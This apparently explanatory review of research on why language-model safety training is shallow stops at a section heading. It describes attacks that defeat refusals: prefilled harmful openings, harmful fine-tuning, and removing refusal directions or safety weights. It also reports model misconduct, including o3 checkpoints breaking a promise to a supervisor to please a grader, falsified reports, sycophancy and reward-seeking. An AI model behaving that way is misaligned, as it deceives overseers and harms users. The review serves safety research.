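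The Llama chat model began its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and base models learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore settle in a local optimum where it makes the opening words of a refusal likely and changes little else.

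The reason this looks safe in testing is that probabilities multiply:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening).

If both factors start at 0.9, the model gives harmful answers 81% of the time. Cutting the first factor to 0.001 lowers the rate to below 0.1%, even if the second stays at 0.9. A test that only samples complete answers would hardly distinguish this model from one that had also learned to stop partway through a harmful answer. The difference appears when the opening comes from outside the model, and the chat models' rate of harmful answers then rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer.

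Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked at which tokens mattered rather than which positions. They identified tokens that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B favoured more than the base version did when answering harmful questions. The top 50 included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the favoured tokens raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%. A few words are therefore enough to produce a refusal, but the small effect of blocking them is weak evidence that safe answers depend on them.

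### Why refusal is learned quickly and then stalls

Part of the explanation is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't naturally write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, once a model opens nearly all its answers with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful continuations that a penalty could correct.

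A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let p be the probability of a harmful opening and q the probability that the rest is harmful after such an opening. Training reduces pq by gradient descent on the log-odds of each, and the opening learns ten times as fast as the rest (an invented figure). The two learning speeds are then

opening: 10 × p(1 − p)q

rest: p × q(1 − q).

| Time | p | q | Harmful answers overall |
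|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 81% |
| 14 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.9% |
| 116 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.09% |

Harm falls by 99% in the first 14 units of time, and the next tenfold reduction takes about 100 more. The rest of the answer barely improves because its learning speed is proportional to p, which is soon close to zero. This shallow result depends on the opening learning faster. If both parts learned equally fast, each would be at 0.1 when overall harm reached 1%.

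A theory of preference training gives some reason to expect that it does. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, analysed DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. In their setting, a model learns to say yes to some statements and no to others. They call a behaviour more *distinguishable* if the average internal representations of the two kinds of statement are further apart. If a representation consists of d numbers and the distance is d^Δ, then after t steps the output layer's weights have moved by at most

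6β′ηt × d^(Δ − 1/2),

where η is the step size and β′ a rescaled version of DPO's β. With d = 4,096, lowering Δ from 1/2 to 1/4 makes this bound eight times smaller. An upper bound can't prove that distinguishable behaviours learn faster, but a second theorem guarantees that the model's decision boundary improves at a rate that grows with distinguishability.

When a model learns several behaviours together, the more distinguishable ones also benefit disproportionately from each update. Let bᵢ be the difference between the two averages for behaviour i. The first update points along the mean of all the bᵢ, and its benefit to each behaviour is proportional to the dot product of that mean with bᵢ. For two behaviours at right angles, with differences of length 3 and 1, the dot products are 4.5 and 0.5, so the first behaviour gains nine times as much from the update although it is only three times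 as distinguishable.

When researchers trained Llama-2-7B on statements about personality traits and beliefs, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours. This held when they trained the whole network and when they trained two behaviours together. Results on Mistral-7B were similar.

None of those behaviours was refusal, so applying the result to safety training is an inference, though a plausible one. A pretrained model already represents blatantly dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, and refusals of almost all of them can begin with the same words. Dangerous requests in technical language and half-written harmful answers are probably less distinct from harmless text and more varied.

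DPO's loss can also limit how much training changes the later tokens of an answer. In each update, a pair of answers has a weight of σ(−m), where m is β times how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.007 when m reaches 5. Log-probabilities add up across tokens, so a large change to the opening tokens can account for much of m, leaving the pair with little influence over the later ones.

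### Training the later tokens

If missing data is the problem, developers can create it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 *recovery examples*, in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the training samples had no harmful text before the refusal, and the other half had between 1 and 100 tokens of it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and, to preserve its usefulness, on ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers.

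The table gives the share of harmful answers when the answer already began with harmful text:

| Harmful tokens already present | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training covered all of these lengths, so the method closely resembles the test, but harmful answers also fell under two other kinds of attack, from 36.5% to 18.4% under one and from 54.9% to 11.3% under the other.

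More recent work changes the order of training instead of adding unnatural text. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their original safeguards, so the safety behaviour had to come from the new training. They sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers by difficulty, counting a pair as easy if the untrained model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe one.

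Training then ran in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Within each stage, the share of pairs in use grew as

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²),

where T is the length of the stage and c₀ the starting share. With c₀ = 0.1, half the stage's pairs are in use after a quarter of the time, and the hardest ones enter slowly. After each stage, the current policy became the new reference model for DPO.

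To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. In natural logarithms, that makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the staged method.

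Even standard DPO therefore had some effect well beyond the opening, perhaps because it trains on complete unsafe answers. The staged method roughly tripled the total reduction across all measured positions, so it seems to have strengthened the effect overall more than it shifted it towards later tokens.

Updating the reference model probably contributes. When the reference equals the current policy, m is zero again, and every pair returns to its full weight of 0.5. But this can't explain the whole gain, because an existing method, Curri-DPO, also updates the reference between stages and did less well. These are the shares of harmful answers when the answer began with harmful text:

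| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Gradual introduction of harder pairs, one stage | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Curri-DPO (stages, shuffled within each) | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Stages with gradual introduction | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about 3 points, and over-refusal stayed near zero. The remaining failures show that a model can still produce other harmful continuations after training makes particular unsafe tokens unlikely. In a smaller test with one run per model size, the staged method's advantage over standard DPO on unfamiliar harmful requests grew from 1.6 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 29 points at 8 billion, mainly because standard DPO did worse on the larger models.

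### How much of the network carries refusal

A network represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be strongly or weakly present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

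Later work has complicated this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. The directions for these kinds differed, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees). But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time on the kinds unrelated to safety.

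*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two related findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack stops it from refusing.

Finding a single direction that controls a behaviour is weak evidence that the model learned the behaviour shallowly. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment and language, and nobody concludes from this that models understand language only superficially. A direction that controls a behaviour may itself be the output of a long computation.

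Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, examined the weights of two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and for general tasks, then isolated the roughly 3% that mattered for safety but not for general ability. A second method, which divides each weight matrix into simple components called ranks, gave about 2.5%. Without these regions, the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests in some tests, while average accuracy on general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

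The 3% includes only the safety weights that general ability doesn't also depend on. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those important for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%. This overlap makes sense, since refusing a request requires understanding it. General ability was also easy to damage. Removing a random 10% of the weights brought accuracy below 50%, so a small critical region is not unique to safety.

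Freezing weights chosen for their importance to safety did not preserve safe behaviour during further fine-tuning. With 67% of the model's weights frozen, compliance with harmful requests still rose to 89%, compared with 94% when none were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested more directly whether safety occupies its own part of the network. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This part led to better mathematics performance in the first case and more harmful behaviour in the second than an equally large part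 along random directions did. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

In another test, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the part of the fine-tuning change that lay along the safety directions reduced both harmful behaviour and mathematical accuracy. The researchers also compared the main directions of the mathematics, harmful and safety changes. The mathematics and harmful changes overlapped most in the ordinary chat models, whereas the mathematics and safety changes overlapped most in models trained only for safety.

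Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region in the activations either. This finding and Arditi and colleagues' can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests each vary mainly along 50 directions, 49 of which are shared. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap score would be 49/50, or 0.98, yet the remaining direction could still distinguish the two kinds of request perfectly.

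### How easily later training reverses it

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly undo refusal. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The gradients and the changes in probability were largest at the first few tokens of the answer.

To test whether the damage depended on those tokens, they designed a fine-tuning method that resists changes there. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

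w = 2σ(βₜ × (log π_old − log π_new)),

where π_old and π_new are the token's probabilities under the original chat model and the model in training. At the start w is 1. If training has raised a token's log-probability by 3, w is 0.005 when βₜ = 2, the value used for tokens two to five, and 0.85 when βₜ = 0.1, the value after that. The opening tokens soon stop changing while the later ones keep learning.

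After harmful fine-tuning, 4.6% of Llama's answers were harmful with this method, compared with 88.9% with the standard method. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models could still learn useful tasks, though Llama's accuracy on mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Protecting five tokens preserved most of the refusal behaviour, which is stronger evidence than the KL measurements alone that refusal depends on the opening of an answer.

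Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it compresses the data best overall by prioritising the largest dataset.

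Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a much smaller one D₂ (safety training), and then receives a still smaller amount of new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, compression of D₂ changes |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as compression of D₁. They summarise this as a law of springs:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ.

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset, ΔKLᵢ is the change in the model's divergence from it, and F is the same for every dataset. The datasets act like two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 20 million of safety data, the pretraining dataset is 100,000 times as large, so a disturbance that increases the model's divergence from the pretraining data by 0.00001 would increase its divergence from the safety data by 1.

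The proof assumes that a few patterns in each dataset are very common and most are rare. It also treats all the data as one pool, regardless of training order. In practice, a small safety dataset can transform a model's behaviour largely because it comes last. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why small datasets are vulnerable than for calculating how much safety a model will lose.

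Ji and colleagues' experiments support parts of the theory. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from another. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for one model on safety data. The lower loss might also only mean that earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

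In another experiment, researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was also steeper for larger Qwen models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

The effect of extra pretraining data fits the spring formula, but the effect of extra safety data seems to contradict it, because more safety data should make the spring stiffer and the change smaller. Ji and colleagues argue that the model returns faster because more safety training takes it further from its pretrained behaviour.

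Im and Li offer a different mechanism. After DPO training, a model's internal representations of preferred and rejected statements were further apart. According to their theory, this separation makes any rule that depends on the distinction faster to learn, including the reverse of the original rule. When they swapped the labels, the trained models learned the reversed preferences faster than the base models did.

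### Safety against capability, or post-training against pretraining

These measurements show that safety behaviour can be concentrated and fragile. The evidence that it is more so than a capability is much weaker, since that requires comparing safety and capability training on the same tests.

The formula in the theory of elasticity depends on the amount of data, not on whether the data concerns safety, so it predicts the same weakness for any skill learned from a small dataset. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern of rapid decline when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

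Capability training can also make very concentrated changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. For each weight matrix, they calculated the total change during training and kept only its largest rank-one component, which is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with about 8,200. After rescaling, these components were enough to reach an average of 99.17% of the fully trained model's performance.

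This figure somewhat overstates how much of the improvement survived, because it compares total accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and the rank-one version scored 79.2%, it would keep 99% of the final accuracy but 92% of the gain. Even so, the change that matters for reasoning is at least as simple as anything researchers have found for refusal. The two results are not directly comparable because Wei and colleagues measured which existing weights refusal needs, while Cai and colleagues measured which part of a change is enough for reasoning.

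The training method appears to matter more than whether the goal is safety or capability. Cai and colleagues found no such rank-one pattern in supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Those methods changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal forum post on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, cites work in which about 80% of weights stayed unchanged under reinforcement learning, compared with about 20% under supervised fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other skills less, so a concentrated change is not necessarily fragile.

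The post suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In one study it cites, the trained models were more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but given around 1,000 attempts, the base models solved more of the problems at least once. Commenters on the post disagreed, pointing to longer training runs that seemed to add new abilities and to game-playing systems that reached superhuman skill from scratch. The post also notes that most of this research compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and that pretraining may differ from both.

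Zhou and colleagues make a similar claim about fine-tuning in their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which alignment changed only a small set of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, refusal is shallow for the same reason that a polite tone or a preference for bullet points is.

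On balance, the difference in depth is better described as one between pretraining and post-training than between capability and safety training. Pretraining uses vastly more data and builds the representations that every later stage relies on. Safety training is usually late and small in scale, but so is much capability fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues, who made the closest thing to a direct comparison, found that useful, harmful and safety training all work through largely the same directions in the weights.

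Some differences between safety and capability would remain even if training instilled both equally deeply. Refusal is a choice between two responses that the model can already produce, so reversing it only requires making the other one more likely. Removing the ability to solve equations requires damaging the skill itself. People also deliberately search for cases where a safeguard fails. A safeguard that works 95% of the time may therefore still fail often enough for an attacker who can keep trying, even though a model that solves 95% of equations is useful.

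A fairer test would teach the same base model a safety behaviour and a new skill, using the same training method and equal amounts of data, and then compare all three kinds of depth. None of these studies did that. In ordinary development, the two don't get equal training, because capability training often continues after the safety data has run out.

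## What continued capability training does to safety

Developers often follow safety training with further training on mathematics or programming, where the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. Refusing a dangerous request or admitting a mistake earns no reward there. These behaviours can still change, because each update makes whole answers more or less likely, and answers differ in more than correctness.

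### How a trait changes when nobody rewards it

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation. George Price published the equation in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. In their paper, the population is the set of outputs a model might produce.

Let P be an output's probability before an update, and s a score for how strongly the output shows some trait. The trait level T is the average of s. The update multiplies each output's probability by a factor ω, so ω = P(new)/P(old). The new probabilities also add up to 1, which means that the average of ω under the old probabilities is exactly 1. If the scores can change too, from s to s + Δs, then, with E for the average under the old probabilities,

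ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

= (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ωΔs]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The last step holds because Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] and E[ω] = 1. The first term, selection, is positive when training reinforces outputs that have the trait more than outputs that lack it. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the scores themselves.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and the trait is agreeing with the user:

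| Answer | Agrees with the user | Correct | Old probability | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| B | Yes | Yes | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| C | No | Yes | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| D | No | No | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |

The average of ω × s is (1.2 + 1.2)/4 = 0.6. Subtracting the old trait level of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.1, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%. Training reinforced C, which disagrees with the user, as much as A and B. Agreement rose only because the one wrong answer also happened to disagree with the user. If B were wrong too, and training multiplied the two correct answers by 1.2 and the two wrong ones by 0.8, the covariance would be zero.

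The transmission term is zero in this example because whether an answer agrees with the user doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. The term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the network. If the update also lowered an internal score for answer A from 1 to 0.8, the transmission term would be 0.25 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.06, and the trait level would rise by only 0.04.

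For a yes-or-no trait, the selection term equals

T(1 − T) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it).

In the example, that is 0.25 × (1.2 − 0.8), or 10 percentage points. If only 1% of answers had agreed with the user, the same difference in reinforcement would have raised agreement by 0.4 percentage points. A rare bad behavior therefore spreads slowly at first, and a check early in the run could easily miss it.

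The ω in the equation is not the same as reward. Mathematics training can affect refusals because all prompts share the network's parameters. An update on a mathematics problem also changes the probabilities of answers to dangerous requests, even if the training data contains no such requests.

### Copying the user's answer

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on the correct answer. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group got no hints. Each run consisted of 100 updates using a simplified form of GRPO with no KL penalty.

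To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it. A score of 0 means the hint had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model always copied it.

When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, sycophancy ended near zero, as in the control group. This makes sense because a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess among four options. When hints were right half the time, one run in three ended with the model following almost every wrong hint. At 75% and 90%, this happened in two runs in three. The sum of the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.016, averaged over the runs in each condition.

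Runs with equally reliable hints ended very differently, so the outcome probably depends on which skill the model learns first. Copying hints can earn reward immediately, before the model has had enough practice to learn the arithmetic. GRPO may then keep the model copying, because if all eight sampled answers copy the same hint, they get the same reward and provide no training signal, even when they are all wrong. The control runs reached 99% accuracy on questions without hints, so the model could learn the arithmetic.

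A second experiment followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on mathematics problems. Features that correlated positively with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally weakened. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving afterwards. A side effect of capability training can therefore be nearly complete while the capability is still improving.

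Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation can only account for changes after they happen, because calculating ω requires the updated model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) offers a short-range forecast. If g_R is the gradient of expected reward and g_z the gradient of the expected trait, a small step along g_R changes the trait at a rate of g_R · g_z, and both gradients can be measured before reinforcement learning starts. With answer length as the trait, this method correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter early in training in all three settings tested. For a safety trait, the sign of the same product would show whether capability training would damage it, at least in the first few steps.

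### Learning to please the grader

The most worrying side effect of continued capability training may be a general interest in the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

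Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents (memos, articles, transcripts) in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

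gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite.

Both beliefs have to change together. When the researchers changed only one in early tests, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared the grader's taste, so a shift towards the grader's preference could have been an attempt to please users.

The team applied this to checkpoints from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed fairly flat when the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional EU law, so the growth was not simply due to later checkpoints becoming more responsive to documents in general.

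One evaluation involved honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it believed the grader wanted results. The gap between these two conditions is still more than five times as large for the late checkpoint on the log-odds scale, which accounts for rates near 0% or 100% having little room to move. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*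 (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The method also produced sensible results on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. In versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a particular party, the largest gaps on short Python tasks favoured that party. Training the same model to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

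These checkpoints had no safety training, so the o3 results show what capability training develops on its own. OpenAI also reports that its models reasoned more about the reward process after extra capability training, even when they had already been through safety training. This observation bears more directly on the order of safety and capability training, but OpenAI did not study it in depth.

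### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post that predates the December 2026 work described below, uses a toy model to study when training should favour thinking about reward over habits that earn reward without such thinking. The post's hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than those habits and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

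A simplified version shows where such a line can come from. Suppose there are N training environments, each with its own trick that the policy uses with probability q at the start. In every environment, the policy also reasons about the grader with probability p. Both strategies earn full reward, and nothing else earns any. Policy-gradient training strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the policy tries it. Each trick gains strength at rate q, and only from its own environment. Reward-seeking gains strength from all of them, at rate Np, if what the policy learns in one environment transfers fully to the others. It takes over first when

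Np > q, or log N > log q − log p.

With q = 10% and p = 0.1%, that takes more than 100 environments. Splitting the same compute among more environments reduces the practice each trick gets but not the practice reward-seeking gets. This advantage shrinks if transfer is incomplete.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause. The team tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. Most arguments about how traits spread during training are still qualitative, and the team offers its measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing them.

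Reward-seeking does not grow in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, but results from one open model are not enough to tell. The o3 trend comes from one run at one company, and its strength varied between evaluations.

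### Why supervised fine-tuning can pull safety down

Developers also add capabilities through supervised fine-tuning, where no reward selects among the model's own answers. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, work out how it changes S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, with one-word answers and updates that adjust each word's score separately, the change is proportional to

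S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive).

The first factor is the T(1 − T) of the Price equation. The other two are

rebound = −S × A + (1 − S) × B

drive = overlap of the new data with aligned answers − its overlap with unaligned ones.

A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different aligned answers, with those probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it uses ten equally often. B is the same measure for unaligned answers. The rebound occurs because fine-tuning lowers the probability of the model's current answers as it raises the probability of the training text. A model that nearly always refuses, and always in the same words, has all of its refusal probability on one answer.

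Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and its harmful answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. The new data are half refusals and half harmful answers, worded as the model would word them.

| Refusals | Rebound | Drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock phrase | −0.899 | +0.495 | −0.404 |
| Ten phrases, equally common | −0.089 | +0.045 | −0.044 |

Safety falls in both cases, as it should when the data are less safe than the model, but it falls about nine times as fast for the model with a single stock refusal. Varied refusals should therefore last longer. Huang and colleagues report that controlled experiments with more and less varied data behaved consistently with this prediction. (Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity puts the weakness down to the small size of safety datasets instead.)

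The theory also predicts that a second round of safety training works faster than the first, because the first leaves a trace even after its visible effect has faded. Huang and colleagues found this in experiments on safety, on sentiment and on models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Developers may therefore need little training to restore lost refusals. The derivation assumes that training examples influence each other in roughly the same way throughout training. Earlier work supports that assumption for short runs of supervised fine-tuning on base models, but the rebound formula doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

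### Erosion and persistence in experiments

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models for safety and for other tasks, in both orders. Models forgot more of their safety training when task training came second than they forgot of the task when safety training came second. They also forgot safety information about some social groups more than about others. The researchers call this *biased forgetting*, and an average safety score can hide it.

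Reasoning training can weaken refusals even when its content is harmless. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Yong and Bach studied open models trained to reason about mathematics or code. Many wrote in their reasoning that a request was harmful and then complied anyway, often after assuming an innocent purpose the user hadn't mentioned. Some were built on base models with little safety training, so reasoning training doesn't account for all of the harmful compliance.

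Other experiments found no such decline. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and tested them on five adversarial safety benchmarks. The models' reasoning improved, and their safety held steady or improved.

For its June 2026 study of "beneficial RL", OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations, in areas such as health, law and engineering, that test traits like honesty and openness to correction under pressure. It then added a small amount of this data to a realistic reinforcement-learning run. Compared with a baseline that used the same compute, the model did better on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can spread good traits beyond the training data, but we can infer little from it about what happens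 when the data contain only mathematics and code.

The result partly replicates. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO and their own data. The trained model was also more resistant to prompts that assign it a malicious persona. The gains on other models were much weaker. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better data than the study used.

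### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Later training | What the tests measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soubki and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic with hints | Following wrong hints | From no change to almost always, depending on the hints |
| Højmark and colleagues | Capability-focused reinforcement learning | Siding with the grader against users or developers | More common later in the run |
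| Yong and Bach | Reasoning about mathematics or code | Complying with harmful requests | More common |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Five adversarial safety benchmarks | Safety held or improved |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning with some beneficial-trait data | More than 50 alignment benchmarks | Most improved |

The *KL penalty* explains some of the difference. Recall that the best policy under such a penalty reweights answers by e^(R/β). For a given prompt, that makes

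ω = e^(R/β) / E[e^(R/β)]

over the whole run. If every answer to a dangerous request gets the same reward, or none, ω is 1 for all of them and refusals don't change. Cho and colleagues prove a result of this kind, giving conditions under which training with a KL constraint causes no loss of safety.

Real networks depart from this ideal because prompts share parameters. The penalty also usually applies only to the prompts used in training, and a small KL divergence on equations doesn't guarantee a small one on dangerous requests. Developers could bound the change in refusal rate by measuring the divergence on dangerous requests, since the rate can change by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 or more allows any change.

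Training by imitation is another likely cause. Several of the models that Yong and Bach studied, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, learned to reason by copying another model's written solutions. Cai and colleagues found that this kind of training changes the weights far more than reinforcement learning does. A model that copies whole solutions also learns to work through any problem to the end, and it may do the same with problems it should decline.

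The clearest evidence about data comes from the arithmetic experiment, which kept the model, the questions and the reward the same and changed only how often the hints were right. That change took the model from ignoring wrong hints to copying almost all of them in some runs. A dataset's side effects therefore depend on whether the unwanted trait happens to correlate with reward, and the label "harmless" is a poor guide to them.

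*Model size* explains less. Ji and colleagues saw safety drop faster at first in larger Qwen models, but nobody has varied size across all these kinds of training. The differences Samyani and Jozdien found between models seem to have more to do with the data and the starting point than with size.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what was measured. Standard safety benchmarks count refusals of obviously dangerous requests, and a reward-seeking model may score well on them because they look like graded tests. The same model could therefore show both Cho and colleagues' stable scores and the o3 trend.

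### Remedies that change the relative speeds

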